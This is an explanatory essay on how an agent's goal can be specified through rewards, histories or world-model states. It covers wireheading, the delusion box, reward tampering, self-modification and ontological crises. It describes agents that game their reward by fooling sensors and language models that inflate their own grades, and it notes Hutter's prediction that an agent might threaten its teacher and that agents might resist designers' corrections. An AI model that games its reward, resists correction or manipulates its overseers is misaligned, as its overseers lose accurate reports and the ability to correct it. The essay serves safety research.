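# Valuing world states or maximizing reward: how an agent's goal survives a change of world model

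## The task and its terms: rewards, observations and world models

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Its designer has to express that goal in a form the agent can compute with, usually a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The rule can be applied to a reward that people send to the agent, to the record of what the agent has done and observed, or to the state of the world as the agent's own model describes it. The choice makes little practical difference for a weak agent, but it matters for an agent capable enough to interfere with its own instruments or to replace the world model in which its designer first defined the goal. A small theoretical literature on these two possibilities took shape around 2011, and most of its vocabulary comes from the general study of learning agents.

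### The agent loop

At each time step the agent sends an action to its environment, which is everything outside the agent, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, a line of text or a thermometer reading. The interaction history is the full record of actions and observations so far, which Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes as h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). The agent draws all its conclusions about the environment from this history and the assumptions it started with.

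Reinforcement learning adds a reward to the loop. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it the dominant technique for training AI agents. The reward is a number that arrives with each observation, and an outside evaluator, human or program, sets it according to how well things are going. A reward maximizer is an agent that predicts its future reward signal and acts to maximize the total. To keep that total finite, the designer fixes a last time step or gives later rewards less weight. The scheme is attractive because it demands little of the people in charge. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that they need only give reward in proportion to their satisfaction.

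The computer scientist Richard Sutton goes further with his "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter are more cautious in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Formal results on when a sum of rewards can represent an agent's preferences typically assume that the present state contains everything relevant from the past, which may not hold for an agent that must work from its whole history.

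A utility function is more general than a reward function. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An outcome may be an interaction history, a state of the world or a whole course of events. Since the agent rarely knows which outcome a plan will bring, it ranks plans by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability under the plan.

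EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × u(outcome)

If a plan has a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 1 and otherwise leads to one worth 0, its expected utility is 0.9. Total reward is a special case of utility, because rewards are part of the history and their sum is therefore a function of it. The important distinction below is between an agent that receives its score from outside, as a number to collect, and one that works out the score from something else.

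The probabilities come from a world model, also called an ontology, which is the agent's internal account of what states and things exist, how they change and what observations they cause. Levine divides it into a rule for which observations each state produces and a rule for how states change under the agent's actions. The agent cannot observe the state directly, so it holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, and updates it with every observation. The model can be wrong. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets its pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination, even though there is nothing wrong with its goal.

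A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the agent infers rather than observes directly. Most of what people want from machines is latent in this sense. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, somebody wants an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video image and a signal from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot. The apricot causes both, but the agent has to infer that it is there.

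### AIXI, the idealized reward maximizer

Much of the argument about these goals concerns AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that plans as well as possible in an unknown environment. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every program that could take in its actions and put out observations and rewards. A program's initial weight halves with each additional bit of length, so simple environments count for most. AIXI discards the programs that its history contradicts, then takes the action that leads to the highest total reward on the weighted average of those that remain. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that other agents may do better than AIXI in a particular environment,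 but none earns a higher expected reward across all environments under this weighting.

The idealization is useful here because it rules out incompetence. If AIXI would do something its makers regret, the fault lies in what it maximizes. Its goal refers only to the reward channel. Making it refer to anything else would be hard, because none of the programs in AIXI's mixture is labeled "temperature" or "apricot", and any ontology it has is, in Hutter's words, "implicit in these programs". AIXI is a poor stand-in for a real machine in one respect. A real agent is part of the same world as its sensors, but Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI, being incomputable, falls outside the class of environments it considers, so it cannot regard itself as one more object in the world.

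### One room, three goals

Suppose somebody wants an agent to keep a room at 21 °C. The agent can run a radiator, open and close a window and move a small mechanical arm, and a thermometer hangs on the wall. An ordinary thermostat could do the job without a world model, at least while the things around it stay the same. Levine observes that if its output is wired to an air conditioner instead, it chills the room, because it increases its output whenever the temperature falls. An agent with a world model could work out what the new wiring does and adjust. It could also work out other things about the wiring, so its goal needs careful wording.

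Under the reward goal, a box on the wall sends the agent a reward of 1 whenever the thermometer reads within half a degree of the target, 21 degrees, and 0 otherwise. A person with a button could do the same job. The agent's task is to collect as many 1s as it can. The room and its warmth are not part of this goal, although whoever installed the box had them in mind.

The history goal doesn't use the box. The specifier, the person who writes the goal, gives the agent a function that counts the time steps in an interaction history on which the thermometer read between 20.5 and 21.5. The agent applies this function to the histories it predicts for each plan and chooses the plan with the highest expected count. Because actions are part of the history, the function can also subtract points for particular actions, such as moving the arm close to the thermometer.

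Under the model goal, the utility function takes a state of the agent's world model as input and returns 1 if the air temperature in that state is near 21. Air temperature is a latent variable, and the thermometer matters only as evidence about it.

When something breaks, the three goals no longer all lead to the same behavior. If the thermometer sticks at 21 in January, an agent with the reward goal or the history goal has no reason to touch the radiator, because the reading it cares about is already right. An agent with the model goal may notice frost inside the window, infer that the air is cold and the thermometer faulty, and turn on the heat.

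### Wireheading

An agent wireheads when it raises its measure of success by controlling the measure itself instead of achieving what the designer meant the measure to track. The term comes from laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centers of their own brains through an implanted wire. In the room, the agent wireheads by heating the thermometer.

An agent that maximizes reward may prefer fooling the thermometer to heating the room. Suppose the room is at 15 °C, and the agent predicts that running the radiator has a 90 percent chance of bringing both the air and the reading to 21. Holding a warm lamp against the thermometer has a 99 percent chance of bringing the reading to 21, but leaves the air at 15. For a single time step, the radiator's expected score under the reward goal is 0.90 and the lamp's is 0.99. The scores are the same under the history goal, unless the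 specifier thought of lamps and penalized them. Under the model goal, the radiator still scores 0.90 but the lamp scores 0, provided the model correctly represents what the lamp does. Everitt and Hutter compare the difference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the most pleasant delusions but cuts off all contact with real life. They suggest that a reward maximizer would enter the machine, while an agent that scores states of the world would not.

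Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* reserves the term "wireheading" for cases where an agent manipulates a "narrow measurement channel", one much smaller than the thing it measures. Armstrong imagines a weather-controlling AI whose task is to raise air pressure. If it builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps in air, it is wireheading. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is terrible, but it isn't wireheading because the pressure really has risen. Likewise, an agent that bricks up the window to keep the heat in makes the room worse but really does bring it to the right temperature. Armstrong admits that the boundary is blurred, since the domes could grow until they merge. *Reward hacking* is the broader term. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any exploitation of a badly chosen reward function,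 and treats wireheading as the special case in which the agent interferes with how rewards are computed or observed.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that even a clever agent cannot be relied on to understand what its reward was for. When people send a large reward to indicate that something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation can refute that reading, since the two have always occurred together. Hutter was less worried in 2012. He thought a robot running AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because doing so would lead to an early death and little reward in the long run, though his predictions also included the robot manipulating or threatening its teacher for more reward. His argument applies only where the hack endangers the agent, and some hacks, such as holding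 a lamp against a thermometer, endanger nobody. By 2016, Everitt and Hutter were treating wireheading as the reason reinforcement learning fails to control generally intelligent agents.

### Ontological crisis

The model goal has done well so far, but it has a weakness too. The temperature example comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which uses it to illustrate this weakness. Suppose the agent's world model is classical physics. The room contains atoms, each atom has a position and a speed, and the utility function computes temperature from the speeds. The agent then finds that a quantum model predicts its observations better, and adopts it. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the utility function no longer has the list of speeds it needs to compute temperature.

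An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined on an old world model and has no clear meaning in the new one. Until something resolves the crisis, the agent cannot tell which states are better than others, so it cannot plan. Quantum theory has a sound notion of temperature, for example, but an agent's new quantum model may not include that notion explicitly, and an old goal about temperature doesn't specify how to find it or recognize it as the right replacement. Smaller changes of model can cause the same problem. If the first model gave the room a single temperature and a better one has warm air at the ceiling and a cold draught along the floor, "the temperature of the room" no longer refers to one number.

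The specifier could forbid the agent to change its model, but de Blanc remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. If the agent learned the model itself, defining a goal in terms of that model may be hard from the start. Everitt and Hutter note that when the internal representation is opaque to the designers, as in a neural network, they may not know which part of it represents the temperature. The reward goal and the history goal avoid these problems. Thermometer readings and rewards keep the same form whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes, and AIXI, whose goal is defined in terms of its rewards, never faces the crisis. De Blanc still finds this solution unsatisfactory, because the builders of an agent care about changes in its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

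A goal defined in terms of signals keeps its meaning through every change of model, but the agent can satisfy it by any means that produces the right signals, including the lamp. Defining the goal in terms of modelled states instead means the agent gets no credit for using the lamp, but the goal then depends on concepts that a better model may drop.

### The specifier's three decisions

The specifier must first choose what the agent scores. The main alternatives to reward are the agent in Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which scores possible future histories with its current utility function, and Hibbard's design, which computes utility from the states of a learned world model. If the goal refers to modelled states, the specifier must then decide how to carry it over when the agent replaces its model, a problem for which de Blanc proposed an early procedure. The last decision is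 how to teach the agent a goal that nobody can write out by hand. The obvious method is to use human feedback. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* is largely about how an agent can learn the wrong thing from that feedback.

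## Choosing what the agent scores: reward, observations or modelled states

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau reduced the case against reward to one imagined device, the delusion box, which lets an agent choose what it observes. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action that goes out into the world and a small program that goes to the box. Observations pass through the box on their way to the agent, and the program can replace them with anything, including the maximum reward of 1. At the start, the program leaves them unchanged.

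The agent isn't certain that its environment contains a box. Let P be its probability that there is one, and r the average reward it would earn per step in that case without using it. Ring and Orseau compare the expected reward of the two courses:

Using the box: at least P

Not using it: at most rP + (1 − P)

The agent assigns probability P to the box existing. If the box exists, using it earns 1 per step and honest work earns r. If it doesn't, trying to use it earns at least 0 and honest work earns at most 1, the perfect reward. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward whenever P > rP + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that puts the probability at 0.75 can expect at least 0.75 per step from trying the box and at most 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 from honest work. Doing the job better raises the threshold, to about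 0.91 at r = 0.9, but an agent that has already explored its surroundings may well be surer than that.

Hutter hoped that a robot would leave its reward system alone because hacking it leads to an early death. Ring and Orseau also consider a mortal agent, whose code the environment can read and overwrite. In the special case they analyze, the environment can only swap the agent for a "simpleton" that repeats one action and gets no reward. The best possible reward maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its own code intact. Despite the danger, it still sets its reward to 1 through the box, but it keeps receiving other information about the world, which it uses to protect itself. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems, and the results concern idealized agents, but the reasoning is short enough to check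 by hand.

Some training schemes for language models come close to installing such a box, because the model grades its own work and the grade feeds into its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested the extreme case on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On one-sentence news summaries, a Llama model that received its own grade as reward soon averaged a reward of about 0.95 per answer, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was an outside score. Part of the inflation was overconfidence, since grades on this task exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on reward. The gap was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37. Inflated grades did not always displace the task, as Mistral still got about three-quarters of its arithmetic right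 while overgrading itself. Writing down a high number is about the easiest hack possible, so the experiment is evidence for the incentive but provides little evidence about whether a model would find a less obvious channel.

### Scoring the history with a function the agent already has

Dewey concluded that reinforcement learning, when used in the real world, can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. His alternative changes one term in the agent's decision rule. Write h for the history so far, a for the action under consideration, and h′ for a complete history up to the last time step, m. In this notation the reward maximizer picks the action with the highest value of

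Σ P(h′ | h, a) × (rₜ + … + rₘ)

and the observation-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h′ | h, a) × U(h′)

Both agents assign the same probabilities to the same histories. In the upper formula, the score consists of numbers the agent receives from outside during the predicted future, so anything that increases those numbers counts as success. In the lower formula, the agent computes the score by applying its current function U to the whole predicted record.

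This matters most when the agent could rewrite its own goal. Suppose the room-heating agent considers replacing U with a function that gives every history the top score. It evaluates this plan, like any other, with its current U, so the score the new function would give is not part of the formula. An agent running on the new function would have no reason to heat the room, so the predicted histories contain few warm readings and get a low score from U.

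A similar argument applies to memory. The agent could fill its memory with a long false record of warm readings, but it applies U to the history it predicts will actually happen, which includes the falsification and the thermometer's real readings afterwards. The later agent would be wrong about how well it had done. It would probably also plan worse, which gives the present agent a reason not to falsify its memory.

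Tampering with the sensors is harder to rule out, because it changes the true history. If the agent holds a lamp to the thermometer, readings of 21 enter the record. Dewey's defense is that the record also includes the agent's actions, so a function that captures what the designers care about can discount readings that followed a maneuver with a lamp. But this works only if U already reflects how far each reading can be trusted, given everything that came before it. A function that just counts warm readings fails. One that subtracts points for moving the arm near the thermometer deals with the lamp, but not with a mirror that throws sunlight on the thermometer from across the room. Dewey did not expect anybody to write out a complete function by hand, and proposed agents that learn it from evidence.

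Ring and Orseau describe a goal-seeking agent that has no reward signal and whose utility function ignores actions altogether. It gets utility once, when its observations satisfy a fixed test, and the value halves with every step of delay. If three observations would pass the test, but producing them without the box takes six steps, the agent turns to the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 2³⁻⁶, or one in eight. Of the four kinds of agent they examine, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has made up itself teach it nothing about the world outside. This helps a specifier who wants an agent to explore, but not one who wants it to bring about a particular state, such as a warm room.

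Any agent can be written in the form of Dewey's agent, so the form alone guarantees nothing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the construction for agents that cannot modify themselves. For any rule for choosing actions, one can define a utility function that assigns maximum utility when the latest action follows the rule and zero when it doesn't, so following the rule maximizes utility. The construction is trivial, because the function must contain the whole rule to compute the score, but it applies equally to a reward maximizer that stays in the delusion box and to a well-behaved agent. Any safety in Dewey's design must therefore come from the particular U and how the agent applies it.

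An arbitrary U may also leave the agent without a best policy. Imagine an environment that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t the first time the agent presses a button, where t is the time step, and nothing afterwards. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter, who use this example, extend AIXI from rewards to utility functions over histories and prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, this means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. A goal such as "the room stays warm forever from some point on" fails this condition, because no finite stretch of readings determines whether it is met.

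Under their extension, it can matter how the specifier interprets programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing observations partway through. If stopping means that the agent has died, the specifier must say what the unfinished history is worth. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it may be just as natural to treat stopping as ignorance about what comes next, and they work out the consequences for an agent that assumes the worst about the missing part. The two readings give the same value for ordinary nonnegative rewards, with 0 among the possible values, but can give different values for other utilities. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. Their extension leaves the choice of U to the specifier, but it gives a large class of goals over histories the same formal treatment as reward.

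### When the agent can change itself

Dewey's argument about rewriting U relies on the agent predicting what it would do after the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues made this condition precise by comparing three agents that can alter their own goals at any step. In their running example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation.

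An agent is called hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It submits the command, because every later position will then seem perfect. An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its later moves as though nothing inside it had changed. The command doesn't change the score it expects, so it may or may not submit it, and it may damage itself by accident for the same reason. Only a realistic agent both uses its current function and foresees the change in its behavior. It works out that a player content with any position would win fewer games, so it doesn't submit the command. A theorem shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The agent can still make harmless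 changes, such as speeding up its code, and its utility function needs no special penalty for self-modification.

Hibbard had already proved a weaker result, Proposition 4 of his paper, under "some usual assumptions", including that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. They also point out that Hibbard's proposition shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true even of the ignorant agent, while their theorem covers all optimal policies of a realistic agent.

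The protection is a drawback when U is wrong, because an agent that guards its utility function against its own changes will also guard it against its designers' corrections. The theorem also does not cover the sensors. The chess agent will not change its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not rule out the agent altering the chess program so that it reports wins.

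*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes interfering with the function that computes an agent's score from interfering with the information that function receives. Judging the future by the current function, as Dewey's agent does, addresses the first problem. The delusion box is an example of the second, for which the paper refers to Hibbard's design.

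### Scoring the states of a learned model

Hibbard's proposal is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history. Out of all the candidate models q, it takes the most probable one:

q* = the q that maximizes P(q | h)

Many sequences of the model's hidden states, z, may fit the same history, so the second step averages over them, weighting each by its probability under the model:

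u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q*) × u*(h, z)

Here u* is the utility function written for that model's states. With the stuck thermometer and the frosted window, the model might give a 10 percent chance that the air is really at 21. A history goal that counts warm readings gives that time step 1 point, and a model goal gives it 0.1.

The agent has to score its plans with the model it has inferred from its real history. If it inferred a new model from each imagined future, it could favor a plan that produces misleading observations, because they would lead it to infer a model under which the plan scores well. Dewey's point about using the current utility function also applies to the model within that function.

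Hibbard's second example puts such an agent in an environment with a delusion box. The agent scores 1 whenever it matches a hidden variable with two possible values, and 0 otherwise. With unaltered observations, it is certain of a match three times in four and has an even chance the rest of the time, so its expected score is 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875. The agent stays out of the box because its observations there would carry no information about the variable, so it would have to guess every time and its expected score would be 0.5.

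Now suppose the goal were to match the observed variable instead. Inside the box, the agent sets that variable, so it can match it every time and earn the maximum score of 1.0. Only the variable the goal refers to has changed from the previous case.

Hibbard's utility function does not penalize the box. The agent avoids it only because the box would block information it needs, and that information is worth the margin of 0.375. Hibbard acknowledges that this incentive can disappear. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned the rules can calculate the hidden variable without observing it, so it would score 1 either way and has no reason to keep observing. This does no harm as long as the agent's model is right, but if the model is wrong, an agent that has stopped observing cannot find out.

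The design therefore needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013) concedes this in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that an agent without one will have much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get shot while drying their hair. This reply is fair for errors that harm the agent. But an agent whose model wrongly treats a lamp-warmed thermometer as proof of a warm room isn't harmed by the error, and it keeps scoring the result as a complete success. Choosing only the most probable model makes this problem worse, because an agent that gives 55 percent to "the thermometer works" and 45 percent to "it has stuck" plans as though the second possibility did not exist.

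The evidence for the design is also thin. Hibbard argues from two small examples and gives no general proof that such agents avoid self-delusion. Everitt and colleagues also note that he shows how the method solves the problem only in specific cases. Still, the examples show that an agent can have access to a delusion box, understand what it does, and prefer to act on the real world.

### A fixed or a learned world model

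Hibbard's agent differs less from Dewey's than it first appears to, because its utility function also assigns a number to each history. The formula for u(h) could therefore replace U in Dewey's decision rule.

What separates the designs is the origin of the world model inside the utility function. Dewey's sensor argument needs a U that can tell a trustworthy reading from a doctored one, and a function with that ability contains, in effect, an account of how rooms, lamps and thermometers behave. The specifier could even write it in Hibbard's form, with a hand-built model M in place of q*:

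U(h) = Σ P(z | h, M) × v(z)

where v(z) counts the time steps on which the air is warm. M stays as the specifier left it. If M contains no mirrors, the agent may learn all about mirrors for the purpose of predicting its observations, while its utility function continues to credit the sunlit thermometer. It would then know exactly how to exploit the gap. Hibbard's utility function uses the model that the agent has learned, so once the agent understands what the mirror does, the trick stops paying.

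In exchange, whoever specifies the goal can no longer write it directly in terms of the model's states, because nobody knows those states until the agent has learned them. Hibbard proposes writing specifications, such as a description of a particular person, for the agent to match to structures in whatever model it learns. He accepts that this method builds in assumptions about the environment and will not work in every environment, but he expects it to work for machines that people design to act in the physical world. Even for these machines, a match holds only for the model in which the agent made it.

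## Carrying the goal over when the world model is replaced

Suppose the room-heating agent replaces its classical physics model with a quantum one, without any change to its goal. Whether the agent can still use that goal depends on what the specifier chose to score.

### The three goals after the switch

The reward maximizer keeps collecting 1s from the box on the wall. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) builds a similar stability into its formal account of agents that revise their beliefs about cause and effect. One variable in every model stands for utility, and the paper calls it perhaps reasonable to assume that the agent can determine this variable whatever else she observes, although its results do not need the assumption. The assumption is plausible when utility is a number arriving on a wire, but it assumes away the difficulty when utility depends on the warmth of a room.

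De Blanc objects to this escape because a reward is only a proxy and the agent may manipulate whatever supplies it. The objection becomes stronger as the world model improves, because an agent that better understands the thermometer's electronics has more ways to produce a reading of 21.

A fixed utility function over histories also survives the replacement, at least formally. The simple version counts warm readings and contains no physics. The careful version contains the specifier's hand-built model M, which is still classical, so the gap that the mirror exposed reappears. If a weak electric field shifts the thermometer's reading through an effect that only the quantum model includes, the planner can use that effect, and the utility function will count the result as warm air.

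The careful version also fails when the history contains something that M rules out. It weights hidden states by P(z | h, M) = P(z, h | M) / P(h | M), so the divisor is zero and the history's utility is undefined. If M makes the history merely very improbable, its utility depends on whichever far-fetched classical explanation fits it least badly.

Hibbard's design avoids the split because the planner and the utility function share one learned model. The drawback is that the agent must bind its goal's descriptions again when that model changes. If it had bound "temperature of the air in this room" to a structure in the classical model, it must find a structure in the quantum model that fits. Hibbard accepts that a binding may change as the agent learns, or may fail and leave the agent in an ontological crisis.

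Hibbard also points out that the agent chooses its model by how well each candidate explains the recorded history, but evaluates its goal on the future states its plans would bring about. This keeps wishful thinking out of the model. If the agent chose models by the utility it could expect under them, it would tend to favor a model in which rooms never get cold. Rebinding must also avoid choosing by expected score, since an agent that chose among possible meanings of "temperature" that way would pick the easiest one to satisfy. But a choice based only on past observations gives no preference to models that keep the concepts the goal needs.

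### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc's procedure builds a map between the states of the two models and uses it to transfer the old utilities to the new model, rather than looking for a matching concept. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

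The map, φ, takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states r that it maps to:

u₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × u₀(r)

Because each new state's score is an average of the old states' scores, it cannot be higher than the best old score or lower than the worst, whatever the agent has discovered.

De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on how anybody labels their states. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should simply relabel, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. To achieve this, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict an action in the new model, the agent translates its state into the old model with φ, takes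 the action there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right observations:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the true distribution and q the approximation. It is 0 when the two agree, and infinite if q gives no probability to something that p allows. A program adjusts both maps to make the total divergence as small as it can. (The formula that de Blanc prints for this total has an extra map in each observation term, so the matrix dimensions do not match. The conditions in the paper's text do match, and they are the ones above.)

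In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The following table shows the translation given by the best map de Blanc's program found. The last column applies the same map to a goal that the paper does not consider.

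| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility for "stand at the right end" | Utility for "stand in the third cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal "stand at the right end" carries over exactly, but "stand in the third cell" does not. Its old utility is 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, so the new utility of each cell is the probability that φ maps it to old cell 3. That probability is 0.496 for the new third cell and 1 for the fourth, so the agent walks to the fourth. This is right if the specifier meant "one step from the right end", but wrong if they chose the third cell from the left because there is a charging point beside it. The map ignores labels by design, so it can't be used to distinguish these two meanings.

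The near-even split of the middle cell follows from the choice of measure. Only an end cell gives an end reading, so the sensors determine how the end cells are mapped. The inner cells all give the same reading, so their mapping depends on the moves. Suppose φ sent the new middle cell entirely to old cell 2. A step left in the old model would then reach the left end, which translates back to new cell 1. The true result is new cell 2, which would get no probability, so the penalty would be infinite. Sending the middle cell entirely to old cell 3 fails in the same way for a step right. The map therefore has to split the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3, which produces the 0.496.

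In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader asked why the paper uses this divergence, which is not even symmetrical. The choice affects the goal the agent ends up with in the corridor. A measure with a finite penalty for such errors might have allowed a different split, which would have given the middle cell a different utility.

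Even the best map simulates the middle of the corridor poorly. A step right from the new middle cell leads to cell 4, but translating that cell into the old model, stepping right there and translating back gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and cell 5 a probability of nearly 0.50. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true for the ends of the corridor, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

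The goal that survived intact hardly needed translating. The agent can see when it is at the right end, so a goal over histories that counted those observations would have produced the same behavior. The translation is least reliable among states that produce similar sensor readings, and those are the states for which whoever specifies the goal would most want it to be about the world instead of about signals.

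The program searched by hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes as long as they improve the fit. It found several local optima, maps that no small change improves although better ones may exist, and the published map is the best of ten runs. The method works only for finite models with fixed sensors and actions, and de Blanc says it is computationally intractable for large ones. It cannot handle a continuous model of a room full of air, so it does not solve the classical-to-quantum case that motivates the paper. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point for the subject. Another reader in the same discussion thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", given how many hard philosophical problems the choice of an ontology involves. The third-cell goal gives this view some support, since even with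 five cells the algorithm resolves an ambiguity without alerting the specifier, who might have wanted to resolve it.

### Whether the agent has to change ontology at all

One objection to this whole setup is that the crisis may never happen. Suppose the agent's prior, its initial probabilities for different accounts of the world, uses the same ontology as its utility function. Updating on evidence only moves probability among the hypotheses already in the prior, so if all of them describe classical particles, no observation can make the agent believe in anything else. If the prior is rich enough, the agent will find a classical arrangement that reproduces its quantum observations, perhaps hidden machinery that computes what every instrument should show. With a poorer prior, it will become more and more confused. Its utility function still applies in both cases.

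The objection is correct about such an agent, but it does not help the person in the cold room. The particles in the agent's model are now whatever the contrivance requires, and their speeds may have little to do with how warm anyone feels. Several contrivances may also fit the observations equally well but imply different temperatures.

For practical use, de Blanc suggests something close to the agent in the objection. The programmer gives the agent a probability distribution over many ontologies, for example a family of ontologies that differ in a few parameters. The programmer specifies the utility function on one of them and has it translated to all the others before switching the agent on, so the agent starts with a complete utility function. This would work for corridors of unknown length, but not for physics that nobody has thought of yet, because the programmer could not write down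 the family of ontologies.

### When a concept must reappear in the new model

A specifier who cannot list the future models might look for concepts that any of them would have to contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a latent variable is guaranteed to be such a concept. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the parts by a latent variable, and anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Call the old model's latent Λ and the new one's Λ′. The aim is for Λ to be a function of Λ′, whatever Λ′ turns out to be, so that an agent could compute the old quantity from the new model.

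The guarantee holds exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition is that the observables are independent given Λ, which the setup already assumes. The second is that Λ can be determined from either observable alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, then Λ is information they share. Λ′ separates X₁ and X₂, so it contains everything they share and must determine Λ. Conversely, suppose Λ is a function of the latent in every permitted new model. One such model uses X₁ itself as its latent, which is permitted because once X₁ is known, seeing it again adds nothing about X₂. Λ must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. A comment on the online version of *Natural Latents* explains why the theorem must also assume that Λ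 separates the observables. Without that assumption, Λ could be a constant, which is a function of anything but useless as a concept.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk that contains many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are almost independent, because the molecules move chaotically. Temperature therefore approximately meets both conditions. A new theory that makes the same predictions about the two chunks, and explains what connects them, must contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if the word "temperature" appears nowhere in it. For a room in equilibrium, this answers the concern raised by the quantum case.

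The example uses the detailed states of the chunks as observables, and classical and quantum physics describe those states differently. To apply the theorem across that change, the specifier would need observables that both theories predict alike, such as long series of instrument readings from opposite sides of the room. The example also assumes that the room is in equilibrium. If the ceiling is warmer than the floor, a single room temperature fails the second condition and the guarantee doesn't hold. The theorem also doesn't identify the right variable for the agent. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world.

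The result tolerates small errors, measured in bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). A worked example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, where every value of the bias is equally likely. The variable is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

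An average of this kind gives less assurance about an agent's goal than it seems to. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, where heads and tails are almost equally likely to be in the majority. An agent that deliberately creates unusual situations could end up mainly in the cases where the translation is worst.

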